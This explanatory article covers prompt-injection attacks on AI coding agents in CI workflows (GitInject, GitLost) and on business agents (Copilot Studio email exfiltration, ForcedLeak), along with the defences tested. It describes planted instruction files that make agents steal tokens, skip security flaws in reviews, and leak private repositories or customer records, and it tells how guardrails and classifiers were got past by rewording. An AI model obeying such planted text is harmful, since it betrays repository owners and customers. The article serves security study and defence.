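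GitInject tested five workflows: two for Claude (pull request review and issue triage) and one each for Codex, Gemini and Cline. Its eleven attacks tried to steal credentials, make a reviewer overlook a flaw, find out about private repositories, or run up the owner's costs. Not every attack applies to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. Fifteen worked on at least one model, and every provider had at least one serious failure. All five Codex combinations worked, but two worked only on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

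GitInject ran each attack five times on each model it tested. For most attacks, it then checked the repository's state on GitHub, for example whether a comment now contained a credential. The attacker's text can't influence that check. The check can't detect a bad review, so for attacks meant to produce one, a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compared the review with written criteria. The second model can also make mistakes or be misled, so the researchers read all its verdicts.

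### What simulators missed

Many earlier tests of prompt injection used simulators, which imitate an agent's tools and return invented results. Isbarov and colleagues ran three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task that they had also tested live. In the live tests, the attack worked for 14 combinations and failed for 55.

| Simulator | Working attacks it missed, of 14 | Failed attacks it counted as working, of 55 | Agreement with live runs |
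|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

The last column makes the two worst simulators look best. A program that always predicted failure would also be right 55 times out of 69 (79.7%).

Simulators missed attacks that depended on things that exist only on a real runner. For example, GitHub's checkout action can leave the job token on the runner's disk. In a simulator, an agent that obeyed an instruction to fetch the token found nothing there, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. Simulators also recorded successful attacks that would have failed on a real runner, because they let an agent read a variable or contact an outside server when the real sandbox would have blocked it.

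These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Six of the ten tasks relied on something only a real runner has, so a simulator without it was bound to do badly. The researchers say that the three simulators were not designed for CI, and that one with a realistic runner would do better.

Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and one suggestion was to plant instructions in the error messages of a failed test, where an agent that repairs failed builds would read them. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved a release tag to unreviewed code. But the agent never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because the workflow needed to identify the pull request that had caused the failure, and GitHub doesn't supply that information for forks.

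### Configuration-file injection

Coding agents read standing instructions from a file in the repository, called CLAUDE.md for Claude, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini. Maintainers use it to explain the project's conventions. The agent's software loads the file before the model reads the pull request, and presents it as guidance from the owner. But a review workflow usually checks out the pull request's version of the repository, so a stranger who adds or changes the file can write the instructions for the review of their own pull request.

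This is a variant of the pwn request. In both attacks, the checkout step brings in a stranger's file, which then takes on a role meant for the owner's files. Here the file only has to be read by the agent, not executed, so the checkout is risky even if no later step builds or tests the code.

The old remedy of using the ordinary `pull_request` trigger still helps in part. The attack that stole a Gemini API key needed `pull_request_target`. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the ordinary trigger doesn't prevent a corrupted review or the theft of a job token. They are right about the agent's behaviour, but a fork's job token can only read the repository, so stealing it gains an attacker little if the repository is public. An outsider could also presumably attack the Claude and Codex workflows only if the owner had made the model's key available to a fork's run.

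Whether the attack stole the Gemini key depended on where the researchers put the malicious instruction. Google's tool keeps the key away from the commands that the agent starts, but the tool's own process still holds it. Comment and Control exposed a similar gap in Copilot's filter. An instruction to recover the key failed in every run on all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md.

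Researchers had already attacked coding assistants through instruction files on developers' machines. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a 2025 test that got GitHub Copilot and Cursor to run malicious commands in up to 84% of cases. In that test, the developer had adopted the hostile file from a public collection and was present while the assistant worked. In a CI pipeline, the file arrives with a contribution that nobody has accepted, and the agent runs unattended.

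### Which models followed the instructions

The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, leaving out the attack on costs and the tests of Cline.

| Model | Through a pull request or issue | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
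| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything that came through a pull request or issue, but four of those six followed both instruction files. Training a model to distrust text from strangers doesn't help much if the surrounding software labels a stranger's instruction file as the owner's.

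Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so a model can recognise at least some hostile instructions in a file it has been told to obey. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, recognised neither. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and the results don't show whether training, general ability or the instructions in the agent's software caused the models to respond differently.

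Claude Sonnet 4.6 had twice refused to follow hostile versions of CLAUDE.md during the hackerbot-claw campaign in February 2026, but GitInject's versions worked on Sonnet 4.5 every time. The newer model may have been better at spotting hostile files, or hackerbot-claw's files may have been less convincing.

On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs on a given model or failed in all five, which is unusually consistent for language models. To check whether the results depended on wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 reword two of the attacks ten ways for each route, then tested the new versions on Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions in instruction files worked, and all 20 in pull request descriptions failed.

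Five runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, an attack that failed in all five runs could have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that worked in all five could have a rate as low as 56.6%. A zero in the table shows that particular attacks failed a few times, not that the model is safe.

### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

Any CI service can have this flaw if it puts a stranger's file where the agent looks for the owner's. Isbarov and colleagues also tried two of the Claude attacks, five times each, on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

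| Attack | Where the instructions were | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the review | Instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupt the review | Pull request description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Steal a token | Instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Steal a token | Pull request description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Attacks through the instruction file succeeded on every platform tested. On Hugging Face, attacks through the description also succeeded. The researchers hypothesise that the agent there didn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they didn't examine what the agent received. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't show whether GitLab's own AI products are vulnerable.

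### Reviews that leave out a flaw

Four of GitInject's attacks aimed to get a harmful change past the reviewer rather than steal a credential. The pull request added a realistic security module with a subtle weakness in how it compared secret tokens, and an instruction file that told the agent not to review that kind of code. Claude followed the file, commenting on unrelated matters and describing the token handling as appropriate. In a run without the file, it found the weakness.

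Three of the four attacks used an instruction file, one for each of the three large providers' agents. The fourth put a false assurance in the pull request's description and misled only GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models.

The harm depends on how maintainers use the review. A maintainer who reads every change may still notice the weakness, but one who installed the agent to save time could merge the change because the review looks complete, without any sign that the agent skipped part of the code.

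### Running up the owner's bill

A stranger can also cost the owner money by giving the agent too much to read. GitHub allows 65,536 characters in a pull request's description, which is about 22,100 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7. At $5 per million tokens read, reading it once costs about $0.11. A reply at the test's limit of 32,000 tokens costs another $0.80, at $25 per million tokens written. Claude's action resends the whole conversation at each step, so the owner pays for the description several times, and the measured total was $1.11.

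Even when the model declined to write a long answer, the run cost $0.32. The attack worked on all four providers, including with Claude Opus 4.7, which had resisted every other attack. It may have worked because a request for more work doesn't look hostile.

Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost an owner only $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time, unless GitHub or the model's provider stepped in first. A spending limit on the key caps the loss, although an attacker who used it up would also stop the agent from working for everyone else. A workflow could instead reject very long descriptions before it calls the model.

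### What each defence stopped

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. To check whether each protected agent was still useful, they also gave it five ordinary review tasks: finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests, recognising a false alarm about secrets, checking a security fix, and spotting outdated documentation.

| Defence | Useful tasks completed | Attacks that worked | What still worked |
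|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Not storing the checkout credential | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up costs |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, running up costs |
| Removing Markdown files, including instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, running up costs |
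| Running only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent could no longer merge a change |
| The first three measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A corrupted review through the description, running up costs |
| The first three measures and the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |

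Not storing the checkout credential is the most clearly worthwhile defence. It takes one line in the workflow file, and it stopped three thefts of the job token without reducing usefulness. It also follows the older advice to limit excess authority, so it is worth doing even in workflows that have no agent.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped every credential theft, because each of those attacks needed the agent to run a command. It also prevented the agent from completing one of the useful tasks, which needed a shell.

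Neither measure prevented a corrupted review. Permissions limit what an agent can do, but in these attacks the agent does harm by omitting a finding, which takes no forbidden tool or unauthorised change. Limiting the agent to advice doesn't help either, because the attacker has corrupted the advice itself. A staged write would have the same weakness, since a later step can check a review's format but can't detect a missing finding without repeating the review.

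Removing the instruction files worked better because the stranger's text never got the owner's authority. The tested version deleted every Markdown file, so the agent could no longer review documentation changes in those files. It also left in place other types of file from which agents can load commands and tools. Providers keep adding more, so a list of files to remove soon goes out of date. A workflow could instead take all such files from the default branch, as GitHub now does with the workflow file under `pull_request_target`. Isbarov and colleagues recommend excluding an untrusted branch's agent configuration, but they didn't test a full version of this defence.

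The author filter stopped all nine attacks only because they came from people outside the trusted list, for whom it refuses to run the agent. It would not stop a hostile instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. The filter also lost one useful task in five, and a project that gets most of its pull requests from strangers would lose more.

The researchers recommend combining the first three measures for projects that want to review strangers' code automatically. Two attacks remained, but the corrupted review had worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so with any of the other six models, the attack on costs would probably have been the only one left.

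### Newer measurements of model resistance

GitInject used a small number of fixed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people wrote their own. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and government institutes. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

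No model resisted every attack. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It averaged 2.51% in the coding scenarios, some of which planted instructions in pull request descriptions, comments or configuration files.

These rates are compatible with the zeros in GitInject. If an attack works 0.5% of the time and each try is independent, five tries will all fail about 97.5% of the time. Participants who kept trying still found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Unlike most attackers, though, they could see the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for.

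Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks that succeed on one model can work on others. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time when rerun on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who doesn't know which model a workflow uses might therefore do best to develop attacks on a model that is hard to beat.

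Results from later in 2026 depend even more on who is attacking. Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives a success rate on it of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. But the card warns that fixed benchmarks can give "a false sense of security", and it reports tests in which an automated attacker that learns from its failures made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning turned on. The last column shows the results with probes added, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

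| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In February, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 0% in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. Attacks succeeded more often seven months later because attackers had improved, not because models had become that much worse. A 0% success rate for older attackers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will resist newer ones.

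All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. A safety filter sends Opus 4.8 the requests that look related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This could matter for code review, because a workflow that asks the model to look for vulnerabilities may well trigger the filter and get the weaker model.

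Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios, and says that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up. That is less true of public repositories, where anyone can read the workflow file, copy the project and practise on the copy, as Khan did with Cline. Maintainers could still see repeated attempts on the real project.

The models have changed again since these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements on 9 November, when GitInject's newest Claude model, Opus 4.7, was already several releases old. The researchers told the companies whose agents failed in GitInject about the flaws before publishing, so those companies have also had time to change their agents. Gray Swan repeated its competition through August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026),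 and has since started a three-week public bug bounty on agents as companies ship them. The bounty can also test the software around the model, including how it loads instruction files.

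## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost leak

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, the tool behind GitHub Next's triage agent, assuming that strangers will sometimes mislead an agent. *Under the hood*, GitHub's March 2026 account of the architecture, says the designers expect an agent to try to read and change things it shouldn't, to communicate through unintended channels, and to misuse the intended ones. They therefore applied practices from a decade of pipeline hardening to the agent.

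GitHub Agentic Workflows first became available in February 2026, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, and entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). In July, the security company Noma Security showed that an agent built with the tool could publish text from a private repository, and called the leak GitLost. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the preview ended on 28 October, when GitHub released the tool to every repository on GitHub.com, including those on the free plan.

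### From plain English to a workflow file

A maintainer writes the agent's instructions in Markdown and adds settings for its trigger, tools, network access and permitted outputs. A compiler turns this into an ordinary workflow file. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler accepts only approved placeholders, so a maintainer can't accidentally include a secret in the prompt. It also replaces each action's version tag with a commit hash. In strict mode, the default, it rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permissions or uses a wildcard in its list of permitted websites.

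The resulting workflow has several jobs, which are easiest to follow through a single run that starts when a stranger opens an issue.

### Before the agent starts

The first job checks the role of the person who caused the event and whether the workflow has passed its optional expiry date, which the workflow's author sets. If either check fails, GitHub skips all the other jobs. A public triage workflow has to let strangers pass the role check, for the reasons given in "Checks on who may start an agent".

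The next job cleans the issue's text. It reformats account names so they don't trigger notifications, converts HTML tags to plain text, removes control characters, and replaces links to unapproved sites with the word "redacted". It also cuts the text off at half a megabyte or 65,000 lines.

Cleaning stops some tricks that depend on formatting, but it doesn't remove instructions written in ordinary English. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments to people, but the job converts the comment markers and keeps the words, so the agent still reads them.

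### An agent without secrets

The agent runs in a job with a read-only token. To keep other credentials out of the agent's reach, Agentic Workflows runs it in its own isolated container on the runner and keeps those credentials in other containers.

A proxy holds the model's API key and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A separate gateway holds the credentials for the agent's other tools, including the connector that reads issues and code from GitHub. The agent can use both without seeing the credentials. This closes the gap that researchers found in Copilot and Claude Code, whose filters protected only the shell.

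GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usefulness. A coding agent needs compilers and other programs installed on the runner, so the container gives it read-only access to many of the runner's files and hides selected directories behind empty ones. The containers also share the runner's operating system, and a flaw in that system or in the container software could break their isolation.

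The proxy protects the key from theft but not from use. GitHub warns maintainers not to rely on the proxy to authenticate code already running in the agent's container. Malicious code there could presumably still call the model at the owner's expense.

The agent job also restores and saves a cache. GitHub's June restriction doesn't cover scheduled runs, so cache poisoning remains possible in them. GitHub has since added a `cache-mode` setting that limits cache access for a single workflow or job. The owner of a triage agent that runs every night could use it to restrict the cache in those runs.

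### Network egress control

Egress control limits which outside servers a program can contact. The agent's web traffic has to go through a firewall that permits only the domains on the workflow's list. The setup program drops its permission to change the network rules before it starts the agent, so a misled agent can't turn the firewall off by changing those rules.

The gateway also applies an integrity filter to what the agent reads on GitHub. In public repositories, the default setting hides content written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. Maintainers can choose a stricter setting that shows only merged content, or a looser one that also shows strangers' posts, which a public triage agent needs to read. They can also approve individual items with a label. The filter selects content by its author and status, and doesn't check for malicious wording.

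### Staged writes and the detection step

The agent can't post a comment or open a pull request itself. It submits a request, which the workflow saves as data. After the agent has finished, a fixed program checks that the maintainer has permitted that kind of change and that the agent hasn't exceeded the maintainer's limit, such as three pull requests per run. The program also removes unwanted content, such as links and credentials.

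A detection job then gives the proposed changes and the original prompt to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This agent has no write access and returns only a pass or a fail. It has different instructions and a much narrower task than the first agent, but by default it uses the same AI engine, so the two may share some weaknesses. Maintainers can add conventional scanners that don't depend on a model.

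If the changes pass, separate jobs apply them, each with its own permissions. The job that posts comments can write to issues but not to code. The job that opens pull requests can write to code, but ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reports that a person must always approve these pull requests before they merge. Comments and labels appear without approval.

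These protections also depend on how the maintainer configures the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover write permissions the maintainer grants directly or custom jobs the maintainer adds.

### The older practices behind the design

Almost every part of the system has a counterpart in ordinary CI:

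| Part of Agentic Workflows | CI practice | What the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token and no secrets in the agent's container | Least privilege | The limits have to cover anything the agent might choose to do |
| Separate jobs for reading, checking and writing | Job separation | The agent's output is untrusted even if a maintainer started the run |
| Commit hashes for actions | Pinned dependencies | Nobody can pin the text that the agent will read |
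| Firewall with a list of domains | Egress control | The agent's work still has to reach GitHub |
| Detection job and human approval of pull requests | Review before merge | A model does the first review, and comments get no human review |

The staged write closely resembles the two-workflow split that GitHub Security Lab recommended for fork pull requests. The agent takes the place of the stranger's code, which is reasonable because a stranger may be controlling what the agent does.

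The detection job is the only layer in the table that depends on a model's judgement. The other layers work the same whichever model the maintainer chooses.

### What pinning can and cannot fix

Pinning ties a workflow to an exact version of somebody else's code. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) gave administrators a way to enforce pinning by blocking workflows that refer to an action without a full commit hash. But a hash in the workflow file fixes only the version of the action listed there. That action may refer to other actions by tags that an attacker can move.

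Lockfiles address this problem. GitHub (2026) made them generally available in October 2026, two weeks after a preview. A workflow can keep its readable version tags, while a separate file records the exact commit for each action and for any actions it uses in turn. GitHub runs the recorded commits even if somebody moves a tag. Administrators can require a lockfile, and Dependabot updates the file when it proposes a new version. This should also help users who pin actions get security fixes they would otherwise miss, if somebody merges the proposals.

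A lockfile created before the attack would have protected a workflow from the tj-actions compromise. It would not have helped with the injection flaw in tj-actions/branch-names, because the workflow would have kept running the flawed code. When GitHub (2026) announced the preview, it warned that locking doesn't determine whether a dependency is safe, and told maintainers to review each one first.

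Pinning the action that runs an agent keeps the action's code from changing, including how it builds the prompt and handles credentials. But the model usually runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can change or withdraw it without the workflow file changing, as GitHub did when it shut down GitHub Models. Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same text on different days.

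Pinning doesn't cover the text the agent reads either. A maintainer can review an action and record its hash, but a GitHub issue that misleads the agent may be opened after that review.

### How GitLost worked

In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that ran when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

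In a public repository, Levi's team at Noma wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting and included instructions in plain English. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from a public repository and a private one and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the instructions also named a third repository, which had no README.

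The model didn't comply at first. Levi writes that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, and that the researchers got past them by trying different wordings. He doesn't report how many attempts this took. It is also unclear whether by guardrails he means the agent's own refusals, the detection job, or both.

The demonstration took place in an account called sasinomalabs, so the private text was probably Noma's own. The agent had access to more than introductory pages, which are rarely the most sensitive files in a repository. A private repository may also contain unreleased code or customers' details.

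Levi says an attacker only had to open an issue in an organisation that used Agentic Workflows and wait, but the leak also depended on how the organisation had set up the workflow. A job token reaches only the repository that contains the workflow, so the owner must have supplied a broader credential. The owner also had to let a stranger's issue reach the agent and allow the same run to post public comments. If the agent could have read only the public repository it ran in, it would have had nothing private to leak.

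### Which layers held

Most of the layers worked as GitHub had designed them. GitLost succeeded because they were protecting against something else.

| Layer | Effect on GitLost |
|---|---|
| Check on who caused the event | Probably none, because the organisation's own automation assigned the issue |
| Text cleaning | None, because the instructions were ordinary sentences |
| Integrity filter | Unclear |
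| Read-only token | Held, but reading was all the agent needed |
| Secret isolation | Held as far as is known, since Noma reported leaked files and not credentials |
| Firewall | Did not apply, because the text left through GitHub |
| Check on permitted outputs | Passed, because the maintainer had allowed comments |
| Detection job | Did not run, or failed to stop the comment |
| Human approval | Did not apply to comments |

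The integrity filter is the hardest to judge. By default, it would hide a stranger's issue in a public repository if the agent fetched the issue through the gateway. But the workflow can also clean the triggering issue's text and put it directly into the prompt, and the filter seems to cover only what the agent fetches with its tools. It is not known whether the filter was on during Noma's test or which route the text took.

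The entry for secret isolation depends on what counts as a secret. Before the workflow saves the agent's output, a program searches it for the exact values of credentials that the workflow uses and masks them. This can catch an API key but not text from a private README, which has no known value to search for and whose wording may not show that it is private. The detection model might have detected that the comment quoted another repository, but a maintainer who gives an agent access to several repositories may well want it to quote from them.

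### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and, according to SiliconANGLE, published with GitHub's knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not answered The Register's questions. GitHub had also not yet added a short documentation note that Noma had proposed to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories.

Forkast reports that GitHub did update its documentation, but issued no CVE, security advisory or public statement. The two reports conflict unless GitHub made the change after The Next Web's article, which seems most likely. A documentation change helps people setting up a new agent, but does much less for an organisation that has already given an agent a broad credential and has no reason to reread the page.

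The absence of a CVE is easier to defend here than it was for Copilot's filter, because the leak required a configuration that the owner had chosen, and the token and the staged write worked as configured. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* instead presents GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product. GitHub did allow that configuration, although its compiler rejects other dangerous combinations.

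*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) stated in September that nobody had reported a confirmed case of real-world exploitation. This is weak evidence that there were none. The leak leaves a public comment that a victim could find, but a maintainer who sees an agent quoting a file may not realise that the file is private.

### Reading and publishing in the same run

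Read-only access is mostly safe for a fixed script in one public repository. But an agent that can read private material and post comments can copy private text into a comment without changing any files. This gives it every part of Willison's lethal trifecta, even though the permissions in its workflow file look modest.

This kind of leak was known before GitHub released Agentic Workflows. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison credits Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner with demonstrating a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server in May 2025. Agentic Workflows stages its pull requests and comments, but staging alone doesn't change what they may contain.

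The check on outputs controls whether the agent may post a comment, and how many. Stopping GitLost would have required checking where the comment's content came from. That is very hard to determine from the comment itself, since an agent can summarise, translate or reword what it has read. It is much easier to record which repositories the agent has opened and to refuse public outputs once it has opened a private one.

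Four months before GitLost, GitHub promised similar controls in *Under the hood*, based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of an item's author. The integrity filter covers the author's role. GitHub's summary of the safeguards for the June preview mentions this filter but doesn't mention any rule about public and private repositories. Such a rule would have stopped GitLost even though the model followed the instructions. The Next Web's statement that the flaw "has no code fix" is therefore true of prompt injection but not of this leak.

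Owners can get much of the same protection without waiting for GitHub. The simplest way is to limit an agent that reads strangers' issues to the repository containing those issues. If a task needs private material, the agent can send its answer to a private repository, where a maintainer decides what to publish. Noma recommends narrower permissions and limits on public posts, according to SiliconANGLE and SecurityWeek. It also advises separating strangers' text from the agent's instructions, though the model may still follow commands in that text.

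How much an agent can leak also depends on the kind of output it can produce. A comment can hold a whole README, while a choice from seven labels conveys at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, which is less than one ordinary character. Letting a triage agent choose a label but not write a comment therefore removes nearly all of its capacity to leak text. The person who opened the issue then gets no explanation, though a prewritten sentence for each label would partly solve this without letting the model write anything.

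### Scoped secrets and an enforced firewall

GitHub also plans to extend some of these protections to all workflows, with or without an agent. In its 2026 roadmap for GitHub Actions, GitHub set targets for four changes that bear on the attacks described so far:

| Change | Target for a preview | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on events and actors | 3–6 months | Generally available |
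| Dependency locking | 3–6 months | Generally available since 28 October |
| Scoped secrets | 3–6 months | No announcement found |
| Egress firewall for GitHub's runners | 6–9 months | No announcement found |

The roadmap refers to the attack on Trivy's action in March 2026, so the period for the firewall may not have ended yet.

Owners currently store secrets mostly for a whole repository or organisation. Scoped secrets would tie a credential to a specific branch, environment or workflow file, and a new or altered workflow would not receive it. This would help against campaigns such as Megalodon, in which attackers added their own malicious workflows. GitHub also plans to stop people with ordinary write access from managing secrets. Neither change would have prevented GitLost, because the owner had intended to give the credential to the workflow that leaked the file.

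The planned firewall would run outside the runner, so an attacker who fully controlled the machine still couldn't change its rules. Owners could first record which servers their workflows contact and then block all others. They could also restrict the type of request, for example by letting a workflow download from a site but not upload to it. GitHub's hosted runners have no such limits by default.

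In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of its package firewall, which is separate from the planned egress firewall. The package firewall checks software packages for signs of malicious activity when a runner or coding agent downloads them. Only customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can use it, and they have to configure each runner or agent to send its requests through it. It could block a malicious release like the one from Cline, but it doesn't control other traffic. The planned egress firewall probably wouldn't stop a leak like GitLost either, because that leak went out through GitHub itself.

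## Agents started by emails and support tickets

Companies also build agents like the one in GitLost outside software development, where an email to a customer-service address, a support ticket or a completed web form may start the agent. Most of these agents have no repository, fork or build step, so they help show which CI flaws depend on those things.

### A customer-service agent that answered any email

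In October 2024, Microsoft released a video of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents without writing code. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the agent watched an inbox for customers' requests. It looked up each customer's earlier dealings with the firm, chose a consultant and emailed them the request with some background, all without human involvement.

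Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified copy of the customer service agent. Any new email to its inbox started the agent. It had a file listing the employee responsible for each customer, and tools for sending email and reading records in Salesforce, a customer relationship management (CRM) system. The researchers used a Salesforce test environment, so no real customer's data leaked (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*).

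The researchers sent the agent a series of emails containing instructions. It replied to the first with the name of its file and to the second with a list of its tools. The researchers used those names in later emails, and the agent replied with the entire file, about ten rows long, and then with dozens of complete customer records. Zenity Labs says one reply could hold about 100 rows of a longer file.

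On a public repository, an attacker could have learned much of this set-up from the workflow file. A company's Copilot Studio settings aren't public, but here the attacker needed only two emails to learn about the set-up.

### Microsoft's fix

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that a classifier, a program that tries to detect malicious prompts, now blocked the researchers' emails before the agent saw them. Zenity expects other wordings to get past the classifier, though it gives no example. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told Mitchell that this kind of hijacking is "not a vulnerability you can fix".

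Zenity has a commercial interest in that view, but Microsoft confirmed the behaviour. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) also calls the findings "sobering", although its author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports. It is less clear whether Microsoft was at fault. Zenity described the agent as misconfigured because it gave untrusted users access to privileged permissions. The owner of a real agent would have chosen that configuration, as in GitLost, but Microsoft had advertised the design as an example of what its platform could do.

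Even if Bargury is right about prompt injection, this leak was preventable. The agent's job was to alert an employee, so it never needed to email anyone outside the company. A fixed rule limiting its recipients to company addresses would have kept the data inside the company, whatever the attacker's email said. A misled agent could still have sent a request to the wrong employee. The agent also needed only the records of the customer who had written, but it could retrieve every customer's. This access is harder to restrict, because the obvious way to identify the customer is by the sender's address, which an attacker may be able to forge.

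In February, Microsoft (2026) listed ten misconfigurations it sees in real use, including agents that let the model choose an email's recipient. It recommends restricting which email actions an agent can take and having a person approve high-risk ones.

### ForcedLeak: text that waits for an employee

In September 2025, Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The attack began with the kind of web form that companies offer to conference visitors and potential customers. Salesforce saves each completed form as a sales lead.

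Noma put instructions in the form's description field. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and Noma's instructions. It collected email addresses from the CRM and included them in a request to an outside server.

Salesforce already restricted which servers such a request could reach. But one domain on its list of trusted sites had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Like a version tag in a workflow file, a trusted domain is a name that can later lead to somebody else's content.

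Salesforce recovered the domain and, on 8 September 2025, began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* says administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed. The list blocks the route Noma used, as long as someone keeps checking who owns the listed domains.

| | Zenity's email agent | ForcedLeak |
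|---|---|---|
| What started the agent | A new email | An employee's request to process a lead |
| What a stranger controlled | The email and its timing | The lead's text, but not when the agent read it |
| What the agent could do | Read customer records and send email | Read customer records and produce output that contacts outside servers |
| How the data left | In a reply to the attacker | In a request to an expired domain |
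| Repair | Apparently a classifier | Domain recovered and trusted URLs enforced |

Salesforce's repair would not have stopped Zenity's attack, because the stolen records were in the body of an email and needed no link.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

In April 2026, the security company Capsule Security disclosed a similar flaw on each platform, calling the one in Copilot Studio ShareLeak and the one in Agentforce PipeLeak. CSO Online (2026) reports that the attacks used forms in SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing service) and public lead forms.

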